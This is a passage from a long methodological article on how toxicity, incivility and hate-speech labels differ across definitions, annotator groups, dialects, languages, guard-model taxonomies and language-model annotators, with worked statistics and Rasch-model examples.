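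Political incivility seems closer to toxicity, and researchers have often treated them as the same. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) applies Perspective's definition to "online toxicity and incivility" together. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) notes that people associate political incivility with rudeness, and considers it "reasonable to assume" that a toxicity classifier can identify incivility. Its researchers used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, and labelled posts by hand to choose a threshold of 0.82. A carefully chosen threshold does not make the assumption true, because even the best threshold may separate civil and uncivil posts badly.

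### A test on political incivility

In *Incivility or invalidity?*, Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested whether Perspective's scores can measure political incivility by comparing them with human coding of congressional tweets. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

F1 combines two measures of a classifier's performance. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, and recall is the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

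F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It ranges from 0 to 1, and a low value of either measure pulls it down.

Two different tools can both have an F1 of 0.33. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil. One tool flags 100 tweets and is right about 33 of them, so its precision and recall are both 0.33. Another flags 470 tweets and is right about 94, for a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.94. The first tool misses two thirds of the uncivil tweets. With the second, human coders could read 470 tweets instead of 1,000 and miss only six uncivil ones. The F1 alone does not show which tool Perspective resembles.

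Gervais and colleagues tried every threshold, so a badly chosen one cannot explain why the best F1 was only 0.33. That score also puts an upper limit on how common incivility was in the sample. At a threshold of zero, Perspective flags every tweet, so recall is 1 and precision equals *p*, the share of tweets that are uncivil. F1 is then 2*p* / (1 + *p*), which exceeds 0.33 once *p* is above about 20%, so the true share must have been about 20% or less. If it was close to 20%, Perspective did hardly better than flagging every tweet. If it was 5%, flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of only 0.10, so Perspective's scores contained some information about incivility.

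Perspective also did badly in an earlier test on a different kind of text, American news. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, compared its scores with human ratings and judged the tool inadequate. According to VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021), the raters scored 51 transcripts on a ten-point scale, and Perspective was insensitive to differences at the lower levels of incivility. That would be expected if the tool relies on slurs and swearing, because people can be uncivil in formal language, as when a senator accuses a colleague of treason.

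Political scientists, however, define incivility in several ways, some of which contradict each other. Perspective might do better against a definition closer to plain rudeness. The two tests show that researchers cannot assume the toxicity score measures incivility, but they do not rule out that it does so under some definitions.

### Relabelling the same texts under other definitions

The incivility tests do not show how much of the mismatch comes from the definition, because the annotators and the kind of text changed too. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the definition. They had crowdworkers relabel 1,000 texts from existing datasets of tweets labelled for hate speech or offensive language, Facebook posts labelled for aggression, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The crowdworkers used definitions of "toxic", "abusive",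 "offensive" and "hateful", and a catch-all category for any of the four. Only the term and its definition changed, while the examples in the instructions stayed the same.

Korre and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original labels of other texts from each dataset. They then checked how often each classifier agreed with the original and new labels. The table shows the results for two of the classifiers, each tested on texts from the dataset it was trained on.

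| Labels used for the check | Hate speech classifier, on tweets | Toxicity classifier, on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 82% | 74% |
| New "toxic" labels | 75% | 85% |
| New "hateful" labels | 64% | 61% |
| New "offensive" labels | 64% | 68% |
| New "abusive" labels | 63% | 61% |
| New catch-all labels | 76% | 83% |

The toxicity classifier disagreed with 15% of the new toxicity labels and 39% of the new hate speech labels, so using it to find hate speech on Wikipedia would produce more than twice as many errors as using it to find toxicity. The 24-point gap is large enough to matter even though each percentage is based on at most 250 texts, too few for a gap of a few points to mean much.

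The hate speech classifier's results are more puzzling, because agreement fell from 82% to 64% even though the crowdworkers were given the definition of "hateful" from the project that produced the original hate speech labels. The classifier even matched the new toxicity labels better than the new hate speech labels. People evidently do not apply a definition exactly as written, so reusing a definition is not enough to make a label mean the same thing. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct only partly aligned their own opinions with it.

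Korre and colleagues found that the two broadest definitions, "toxic" and the catch-all, gave the most consistent annotator agreement across batches of texts. But agreement stayed below 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Broad categories may be easier to apply, but that does not make them better measures of a narrower concept.

A category's name is also a poor guide to what it contains. Fortuna, Soler and Wanner compared public datasets of toxic, hateful, offensive and abusive language in 2020 and concluded that dataset makers often use ambiguous or misleading terms for equivalent categories. In 2021 they found that some categories are more useful than others for training a classifier that has to work on a different dataset. A user therefore has to look at the labelled texts to find out whether two labels are interchangeable,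 whether or not they share a name.

### How far the labels overlap

*How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that crowdworkers who used the terms "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" side by side did not treat them as interchangeable. Differences between the definitions and between the crowdworkers explained much of how they used the terms.

A later paper by much the same team, *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), shows how far the labels overlap. Five crowdworkers judged whether each of the terms "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" applied to a comment on political news, and the majority decided. Of 823 comments directed at someone or something, they labelled 148 hateful, 288 offensive and 281 toxic. (These totals are sums of the paper's subsets, because its table appears to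 swap the offensive and toxic totals.) They labelled 216 comments both toxic and offensive, but only 114 both toxic and hateful.

By these counts, a researcher who used the toxic label to find hateful comments would get a recall of 77% (114/148) and a precision of 41% (114/281), for an F1 of 0.53. The same people applied both labels to the same comments, with no classifier involved. A toxicity classifier would usually add its own errors to this mismatch.

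Sarcasm also affected the labels, although none of the three definitions mentions it. Sarcastic comments were more likely than others to be labeled toxic, but not more likely to be labeled hateful or offensive. A reader who compared only the definitions would not have predicted this difference.

### Incompatible categories in guard models

Many developers now use guard models, which check prompts and answers against a list of harm categories. Different providers use similar category names, such as "harassment" and "non-violent crime", but define their boundaries differently. Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda, of the security vendor Cisco, measured the effect of these differences in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 label the same 392 conversations from HarmBench under six definitions of each category.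 Four came from published taxonomies: OpenAI's moderation service, the guard model Llama Guard 3, the AILuminate benchmark and the AEGIS dataset. Berlin and Swanda wrote the other two, one short and one long.

For non-violent crime, pairs of definitions disagreed on between 209 and 587 of every 1,000 conversations. The model and the conversations stayed the same, so most of this disagreement must come from the definitions. A short definition may not make clear whether the category includes copyright infringement, drug manufacture or hacking. A company that trained a filter on one provider's labels and tested it on another's could see a high error rate even if the filter had learned the first provider's category perfectly.

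For hate speech, the definitions disagreed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to the category's tighter boundaries. Another possible reason is that few of the conversations contain hate speech, since HarmBench has no category for it. Almost any definition would then give the answer "no" for nearly all of them. The low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that hate speech labels are interchangeable.

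HarmBench's categories don't match any of the published taxonomies. It splits what other taxonomies call non-violent crime among tags for illegal activity, cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and copyright, with no written rules for where each tag begins and ends. Popular testing tools include HarmBench, so their users adopt its boundaries, perhaps often without noticing.

Berlin and Swanda recommend long definitions that settle borderline cases one by one, and their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, models disagreed on up to 66 cases per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition. With the long definitions, the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The longer definitions made the labels more consistent, but another company may still want different boundaries from Cisco's. Some guard models, including Llama Guard,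 let users write their own policy. Users can then avoid borrowing an unsuitable definition, but they have to write a good one and keep track of changes to it.

### Using a broad label as a screen

A toxicity label that does not match hate speech exactly may still help researchers find it if most hate speech is also toxic, because the label can pick out candidates for people to check. Some evidence supports this use. In the political comments, the toxic label covered 77% of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective performed very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world tests, but still better than academic models.

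A screen needs high recall for the new concept in the texts where the researcher will use it. The researcher can't measure recall by checking only the flagged texts. Suppose the company screens 100,000 comments for hate speech with a toxicity classifier. The classifier flags 2,000, and annotators find that 800 of these are hateful. The annotators then read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged comments and find 10 hateful ones. At that 1% rate, the classifier missed about 980 hateful comments among the 98,000 it didn't flag, so its recall is about 800 / 1,780, or 45%. With only 10 hateful comments in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be between about 31% and 63%, so the company may need a larger sample.

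As a screen, Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers can recognise only with background knowledge. Annotators who see only what it flags will therefore find mostly explicit hate speech, and the final dataset will make hate speech look cruder than it is. The company should have annotators sort the missed cases by type, since an overall recall of 90% could hide the loss of nearly all the implicit ones.

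Low precision is less harmful because the annotators can reject false alarms, but it gives them more texts to read. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators judged only about 5% of content containing offensive language to be hate speech. At that rate, annotators have to read about 20 texts to find one that is hate speech. If nobody checks the flagged texts, the toxicity classifier is no longer a screen, and its errors go directly into the results or the filtered data.

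Dataset creators can make such reuse easier by recording several narrow labels. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) annotated more than 40,000 tweets about immigration with six labels instead of a single one for hate or incivility, and found that this improved both prediction and conceptual clarity. Separate labels also let later users combine the ones that fit a new definition, which is impossible if the dataset records only "toxic" or "not toxic".

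Studies of trends may need less precise labels than studies that must classify each text correctly. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) reports that incivility nearly doubled across 26 democracies in five years, based on a language model's labels for 26.7 million tweets. The study defines incivility separately from toxicity and describes Perspective as measuring a broader construct that partly overlaps with incivility. Still, the study's main structural findings also appear in Perspective's scores.

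This agreement makes it less likely that the findings depend on one instrument. But toxicity scores can track incivility over time only if the relationship between the two stays the same. If politicians replaced formal insults with swearing, toxicity scores would rise even if incivility did not. Comparisons between parties have the same problem when one party swears more and the other prefers polite contempt. To rule this out, researchers need human incivility labels for a sample of tweets from each year and party, including tweets with low toxicity scores.

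## Moving a label to other annotators, dialects and languages

Suppose the company keeps the newspaper's definition of toxicity but hires annotators in another country to label more comments. The new annotators may apply the label more readily than the old ones, either in general or only to comments about certain groups of people. They may also misread a dialect they don't speak. Each case needs a different remedy, but a single yes or no from each annotator doesn't show which case applies.

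### Separating the annotator from the comment

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus lets researchers study such differences in detail. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and paid crowdworkers in the United States to rate them. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators.

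The annotators rated each comment on ten items: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether it is hate speech. Together the items cover a scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The many-facet Rasch model turns the ratings into a position on this scale. It predicts how likely an annotator is to choose one answer, such as "strongly agree", over the answer just below it, such as "agree":

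log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

The left side is the log odds of the higher answer, *k*. On the right, *θ* is the comment's hatefulness, and *δ* is the item's difficulty, which is high for the item on genocide because few comments call for it. *α* is the annotator's severity, and *τ*ₖ is the threshold for answer *k*.

In this corpus, a "severe" annotator calls fewer comments hateful than a "lenient" one. Researchers often use this model for exams, where a severe examiner rarely gives high marks, and here the high marks go to hateful comments.

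Suppose a comment's hatefulness is 1, and annotators answer yes or no to an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a threshold of 0. For a lenient annotator with a severity of −1, the log odds of a yes are 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, a probability of 82%. For a severe annotator with a severity of 1.5, the log odds are 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, a probability of 27%. The two will probably give the comment different labels, even though both use the item as the model predicts.

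A majority vote does not correct for this. Three annotators as lenient as the first would label the comment hateful by majority 91% of the time, compared with 18% for three as severe as the second. The Rasch model estimates each annotator's severity from all their ratings and treats a yes from a severe annotator as a sign of a more hateful comment than a yes from a lenient one. Kennedy and colleagues argue that agreement is therefore unnecessary as a quality check, since annotators of different severity ought to disagree about borderline comments.

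### What the adjustment leaves in

An analyst can compare two annotators' severity only if both have rated some of the same comments, or if other annotators connect them through a chain of shared comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore linked their annotators into a network through shared comments. The corpus also has 70 reference comments with more than 200 sets of ratings each. If the company's new annotators rate only new comments, the company can't tell whether the annotators are more severe or the comments are milder.

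The adjustment also does not remove a tendency that all the annotators share, just as an invariance test misses a bias that all the items share. All the corpus's annotators lived in the United States, so if Americans in general apply the hateful label more readily than Indians do, their ratings would not show it.

The basic model also gives each annotator a single severity for all comments. An annotator with a severity of −1 for comments about women and 1 for comments about Muslims could have an average of 0 and look neutral. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, found that annotators' severity varied with the group a post was about. They asked 857 American adults to label 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups, and fitted a separate Rasch model for each group. Participants applied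 the hate label more readily to posts about groups they considered more competent. Each extra point on an eight-point scale of competence was associated with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from one end of the scale to the other. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these posts, so the effect may be smaller for clear cases.

### Annotators who share the targeted identity

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to test whether annotators judge comments about their own racial group differently. They fitted separate models to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 of comments targeting white people, holding item difficulties constant. For each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds, they subtracted the annotator's severity on comments targeting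 Black people from their severity on comments targeting white people.

The median difference was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. A difference of 0.35 means the odds of a more hateful rating are 1.42 times as high when the target is Black as when the target is white, which would raise a probability of 50% to 59%. The odds barely changed for white annotators. The gap between the groups was statistically significant, but annotators varied widely within both groups, and many had a difference in the opposite direction from their group's median. Annotators also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education.

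Sachdeva and colleagues then fitted a model with an extra term for each annotator's response to each target group. Its results correlated at 0.77 with those of the separate models. Most of the extra terms did not differ significantly from zero. This is weak evidence that most annotators have no such leaning, because a typical annotator rated only about 20 comments, and only some of those targeted Black or white people.

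A third model examined annotator race and target race across the same eight racial groups. In most cases annotators were more likely to find hateful elements in comments about their own group, and the effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. When the annotator and target belonged to different groups, most effects were small and not significant.

Agreement statistics would not have shown these differences, because Black annotators agreed with one another about as much as white annotators did. One weakness of the tests is that annotators also decided whom each comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately about that. If Black annotators more often recognised a comment as an attack on Black people, the selection of comments could depend partly on who rated them.

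### Age, personality and specialised pools

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, a study of age and personality, gives less reason for concern than its conclusions suggest. Its 170 annotators answered a long questionnaire about one hateful and one neutral post. The researchers fitted a 13-item factor model to annotators above and below the age of about 33. Requiring equal loadings did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.36), nor did requiring equal intercepts (p = 0.82). The fit worsened significantly only when they required equal error variances (p < 0.001).

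The researchers concluded that the age groups "do not exhibit measurement invariance" and hold different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. But only strict invariance failed, and most methodologists do not require it for comparing averages. Its failure shows that one group's answers were noisier, which does not mean that its members had a different idea of hate speech. The finding that the weaker forms of invariance held is also uncertain, because the older group had only 27 participants, too few to detect moderate differences in loadings. The results for personality were similar. One test suggested unequal intercepts for conscientiousness and violent content, but its p-value was 0.047 and the researchers ran many tests.

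Google researchers ran a much larger comparison for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. They recruited three pools of American annotators: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identify as neither. Five annotators from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans, and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

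The differences between the pools were mostly small. The table gives the control pool's odds of applying each label, divided by the other pool's odds. A value below 1 means the control pool applied the label less often.

| Label | Control compared with African American pool | Control compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
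| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The gap is largest for threats, while the African American pool labelled slightly fewer comments as insults than the control pool did. A company that looked only at the toxicity label might conclude that it could use any of the three pools.

Two pools' ratings can be close on average but far apart on individual comments. For about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating was at least one point away from the control pool's on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Chance could explain much of this. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two pools of five people drawn from the same population would differ by at least a point on more than a tenth of comments.

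Of the comments with such large differences, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched. The researchers took this as support for using specialised pools, but comments about identity may be harder to judge, so that any two pools would disagree about them more often. Splitting the control pool at random and comparing the halves would have shown how much disagreement to expect without any difference in identity. The researchers accepted only annotators who scored at least 75% on a screening test with explained answers, which may have made the pools more alike than the communities they came from.

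Annotators rating AI output may not all be answering the same question. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 annotators from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity rated 1,000 AI-generated images on how harmful they found each one and, separately, how harmful others would find it. They consistently gave higher ratings for harm to others, and the size of the gap varied between demographic groups. Annotators could read the single question "Is this harmful?" either way, so groups could give different labels even if they reacted to the image in the same way.

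### African American English

The best-known evidence on dialect dates from 2019, when Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate speech datasets linked features of African American English to toxicity. Tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets. All five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in Standard American English.

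A higher rate does not prove bias, just as the gaming site's 60% did not prove that annotators had misjudged its comments. Sap and colleagues also found stronger evidence in an experiment. When they told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. The text was the same, so the change must have come from how the annotators understood it. This shows that the original labels depended on what the annotators knew about the writer, though it does not prove that the new labels were right.

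Errors in the labels also make classifiers harder to test. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites earlier work in which the false positive rate, the share of tweets labelled harmless that a classifier flags, reached 46% for African American English. The true rate could be higher, because if annotators mislabelled a harmless tweet as abusive, flagging it counts as a success. The 2020 study trained classifiers to rely less on signs of the dialect. It notes that a classifier can learn to associate a dialect with abuse even from perfect labels, so better annotation alone may not solve the problem.

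*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) later measured annotators' beliefs as well as their identities. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports. For anti-Black language, Perspective's scores matched the ratings of high scorers better than those of low scorers. Adjusting for how severe each annotator is would not fix this pattern, because the same annotators apply the label too readily to African American English and not readily enough to anti-Black language.

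The Google comparison found no significant difference in African American annotators' overall use of the toxic label. It did not test whether hiring such annotators would remedy the dialect problem, because the researchers chose comments by whom they mentioned rather than how they were written.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also disproportionately flags LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* cites a study in which harmless tweets by drag queens were more likely to score as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or how they worked, outsiders could measure these disparities but could not establish whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of training texts caused them.

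### Other languages and other countries

A classifier can also apply its annotators' labels in places where nobody has checked them. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) tested Perspective on pairs of sentences that differed only in a word or phrase.

| What differed | Toxicity scores |
|---|---|
| An abusive Hindi word, or its English equivalent | 0.10 and 0.97 |
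| "Presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, or "prostitutes in the press" | 0.18 and 0.71 |
| "You are a Tamilian!" or "You are a Californian!" | 0.74 and 0.17 |

The rest of each sentence was in English, so the Hindi example shows how Perspective handled English posts containing a Hindi word, which are common in India. No threshold would classify all these sentences correctly. At 0.7, a moderator would remove the remark about being Tamilian and keep the Hindi insult. A threshold low enough to catch the insult would also remove the remark about being Californian.

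To find such errors systematically, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for local words that were unusually common in tweets with high toxicity scores. They inserted each word into 33 template sentences, grouped the words by their effect on the score, and asked people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores of many sentences, but raters found them no more offensive than words that hardly affected the score.

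Raters in Nigeria judged words the researchers had assumed were harmless to be slightly more offensive than a group of words expected to contain local slurs. Outsiders can misjudge which of a classifier's scores are errors, so local annotators are needed to check its errors as well as to supply labels.

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines for toxicity, then scored English machine translations of the same tweets. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a moderator who removed everything above 0.7 would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in translation.

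Italian tweets scored about the same before and after machine translation into English, which suggests that translation had not softened the insults. Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German.

These results point to a technical fault more than to a cultural difference. A few exact scores made up over 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, whereas scores elsewhere followed a smooth curve. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the pattern. If the fault lay in the model, more German annotators would not necessarily have helped. But it could still have distorted research that compared languages. Nogara and colleagues mention a study that used Perspective to compare Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found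 German messages more toxic than English ones. Some or all of that difference may have come from the classifier.

The scores for Hindi and German come from versions of Perspective in use by 2023 and are weak evidence of how current language models treat either language.

### Error, or a different construct?

Researchers disagree about what to do when groups of annotators label the same text differently. Kennedy and colleagues treat differences in how severely annotators rate as bias and remove their influence from the scores. Amidei, Piwek and Willis, in *Identifying Annotator Bias*, likewise use item response theory to spot outlying annotators and improve guidelines. In this view, a comment has one level of hatefulness, which annotators report with varying distortion.

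Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it implies a correct answer, and they doubt there is one for hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* warns that training annotators to agree can erase meaningful differences in how people interpret speech. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to record systematic disagreement between groups and pass it on to users instead of averaging it away.

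The Rasch model cannot settle this dispute. To compare groups, Sachdeva and colleagues added a term *μ* for each combination of annotator group and target group:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ + *μ*

An analyst can subtract *μ* from the annotator's severity (*α* − *μ*) and conclude that Black annotators have a lower threshold for comments about Black people, or add it to the comment's hatefulness (*θ* + *μ*) and conclude that the comment is more hateful to Black readers than to others. Both versions predict the same ratings. Rasch analysts treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with the items, the annotators or the construct, but they need other evidence to decide which.

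The definition of the construct can resolve part of the disagreement. If "toxic" means likely to make readers leave, two groups of readers may leave at different rates, and both groups' labels can be correct. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave their participants a definition that covers language that "intends to attack the dignity of a group of people". Intent is a fact about the writer, so if two groups disagree about it, at least one is wrong.

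When annotator groups disagree, the larger group may well be wrong. People who often face coded insults may recognise them better than outsiders, and speakers of a dialect may know when a phrase is harmless. Adjusting everyone's ratings to the average would then move those of the better-informed annotators towards the mistake. Discarding annotators whose ratings fit the model poorly carries a similar risk, because someone who consistently applies a different concept can look careless.

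Evidence from outside the labels could help distinguish between these explanations. If Black annotators' labels are better than the pooled labels at predicting which comments make Black readers leave, the difference between the groups contains real information. If the pooled labels predict just as well for every group, there is less reason to keep the groups' labels separate.

The choice of annotators matters most for a majority-vote label. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators belong to the group that a comment targets and 80 do not. If 80% of the members and 40% of the outsiders call the comment hateful, that makes 16 + 32 = 48 votes for "hateful", so the majority label is "not hateful". With 50 annotators of each kind and the same percentages, there would be 40 + 20 = 60 votes, and the label would be "hateful".

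An analyst who regards the gap as error sees the majority vote as a poor estimate of a real quantity, which a model that adjusts for annotator severity should improve. But if the average annotator sets the zero point, the adjusted score still depends on who was hired. In the example, averaging the log odds gives a 49% chance of a hateful label in the first pool and 62% in the balanced one. The analyst therefore has to justify the choice of reference group, and the make-up of a crowdworking site is a weak justification.

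If the groups experience the comment differently, 40% and 80% are both correct measurements, and the majority vote discards one of them. Whoever uses the labels then has to decide whose judgement suits the purpose. A filter meant to protect the targeted group might use its members' labels, while an estimate of how the general public would react should weight each group by its share of the public.

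Keeping separate labels also has drawbacks. Annotators disagreed widely within both the Black and white groups, so a group's majority label can hide the views of its minority. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that publishing annotators' demographics puts more personal data at risk. And moderators still have to make a single decision to keep or delete each comment.

Even researchers who reject the idea of a correct answer need some standard for deciding which labels to prefer. Sachdeva and colleagues value sensitivity that protects marginalised groups but reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. They suggest training annotators from the majority group, where necessary, to reach the sensitivity of the targeted group, partly so that members of that group do not have to label all the abuse aimed at them. This is an ethical judgement that they could not have reached from the ratings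 alone.

Later users can make a different choice only if they have the individual ratings. The Google team published all 382,500 ratings with the pool each came from, so a user can combine them in whatever proportion suits a new purpose. The company in the forum example can't do this, because the newspaper archived only the majority label.

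## Replacing human annotators with language models

Instead of hiring annotators abroad, the company could have a language model label the new comments. A model can differ from the old annotators in the same ways that new people can. It may also interpret the questions in ways that people would not, because the questions were written for people and tested on them.

### The case for model annotators

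Models annotate faster and more cheaply than people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that models avoid human problems such as fatigue and misread guidelines, and sometimes outperform crowdworkers. Using models also spares people from reading abusive text.

Models also handle long written definitions better than people do. Berlin and Swanda gave their detailed definitions to both human annotators and models. When judging whether a HarmBench conversation showed intent to commit a non-violent crime, three people failed to agree unanimously in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. The gap was much smaller for harassment (43 for people and 38 for models) and hate speech (23 and 14).

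Berlin and Swanda then examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models about intent. Some annotators filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, and overlooked that it also belonged to another. Others reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the rules. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind, and that retraining them after every revision costs too much. A model reads the current rules for each conversation.

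The comparison somewhat favours the models, because Berlin and Swanda had refined their definitions by finding conversations on which models disagreed and adding rules to settle the disagreements. They used other data for this, but the definitions were still tuned to the models' difficulties rather than people's. Three models may also agree because they learned the same misreading from similar training data.

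A model may label the same text differently each time it is run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had models score generated text several times and found that the scores varied between runs, in the worst case almost arbitrarily. Newer models may be more consistent, but the company can easily check by having the model label a sample twice.

### Three ways to fit the scale

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether an instrument built for people also works for models. They put the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, word for word, to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated up to 5,990 comments from the corpus. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted the many-facet Rasch model in three ways.

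| Fit | Ratings used | What the fit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | The corpus's human ratings | The hatefulness of comments, the difficulty of items, the severity of annotators and the thresholds between answers |
| Human-anchored | The models' ratings | Only the models' severity and the thresholds; comments and items keep their human-only values |
| Model-only | The models' ratings | Everything, with no reference to human ratings |

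The anchored fit shows how models use the human scale. Suppose the human ratings put a comment's hatefulness at 1, but a model rates every comment, including this one, as if it were half a point more hateful. The comments' hatefulness scores are fixed, so the fit assigns the model a severity of −0.5. The model-only fit shows what scale the models would produce by themselves.

The human-only and model-only fits ranked the comments in much the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. The milder items, such as respect and insult, were also spaced similarly on the two scales. But the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, which suggests that a comment must be more hateful before models answer yes to them. The overall question about hate speech, by contrast, was easier to endorse on the models' scale. Sachdeva and Boudol aligned the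 scales using the sentiment item as their only anchor. Comparing item positions would be risky with a single anchor, but the distances between items do not depend on the anchor.

Two comments illustrate the difference. In one, the writer swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. The other describes violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models said it called for violence, but 75% of people said it called for genocide, compared with only one model.

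Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that models read the severe items more literally than people do, but apply the general hate speech label more broadly. They suspect that safety training has taught models to label almost any negative language near a mention of a protected group as hate speech. The models' answers on genocide may fit the written question better than people's answers do, since the question is about the deliberate killing of a large group of people. The upper end of the human scale may therefore partly reflect how loosely people read the questions.

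### How models use the human scale

In the anchored fit, all nine models had lower severity scores than the median human annotator, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Their scores ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. That gap of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, so if GPT-5.4 chose it half the time, Llama would choose it about 75% of the time.

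Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, and so closer to people (a correlation of 0.52). The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because many come from the same few companies. If the pattern holds, upgrading the model would reduce the number of flagged comments even if the comments stayed the same.

Sachdeva and Boudol next let each model's severity vary by item. In 30 of the 90 combinations of item and model, severity differed significantly from the model's overall severity, whereas chance would produce about nine even at the lenient 10% level. All nine models answered yes to the overall hate speech question more often than their other answers would predict. This matters for reuse because many datasets record only that question.

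Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, significantly so in 82 of 126 combinations of group and model. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jews. Models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. More capable models also generally flagged comments about Black people less readily, while less capable models flagged them more readily. These differences are relative to the corpus's American annotators, so if those annotators underestimated hatred of Muslims, a model that judged it correctly would appear to exaggerate it.

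The layout of the prompt also affected the ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions so that genocide came first, most models gave less hateful ratings. The change was significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of a more hateful rating fell by factors of 1.31 to 1.84. A factor of 1.84 lowers a probability of 50% to 35%. Asking the questions one at a time changed little for most models, but it nearly doubled the odds of a more hateful rating for MiniMax M2.5. Because the prompt is part of the instrument, rewording or rearranging it requires a new check.

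### Agreement among the models

The models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten items. On the hate speech question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the models and 0.66 for people. But that question also had the lowest average agreement between individual models and the median human answer. The models thus shared an interpretation of hate speech that differed from the human one.

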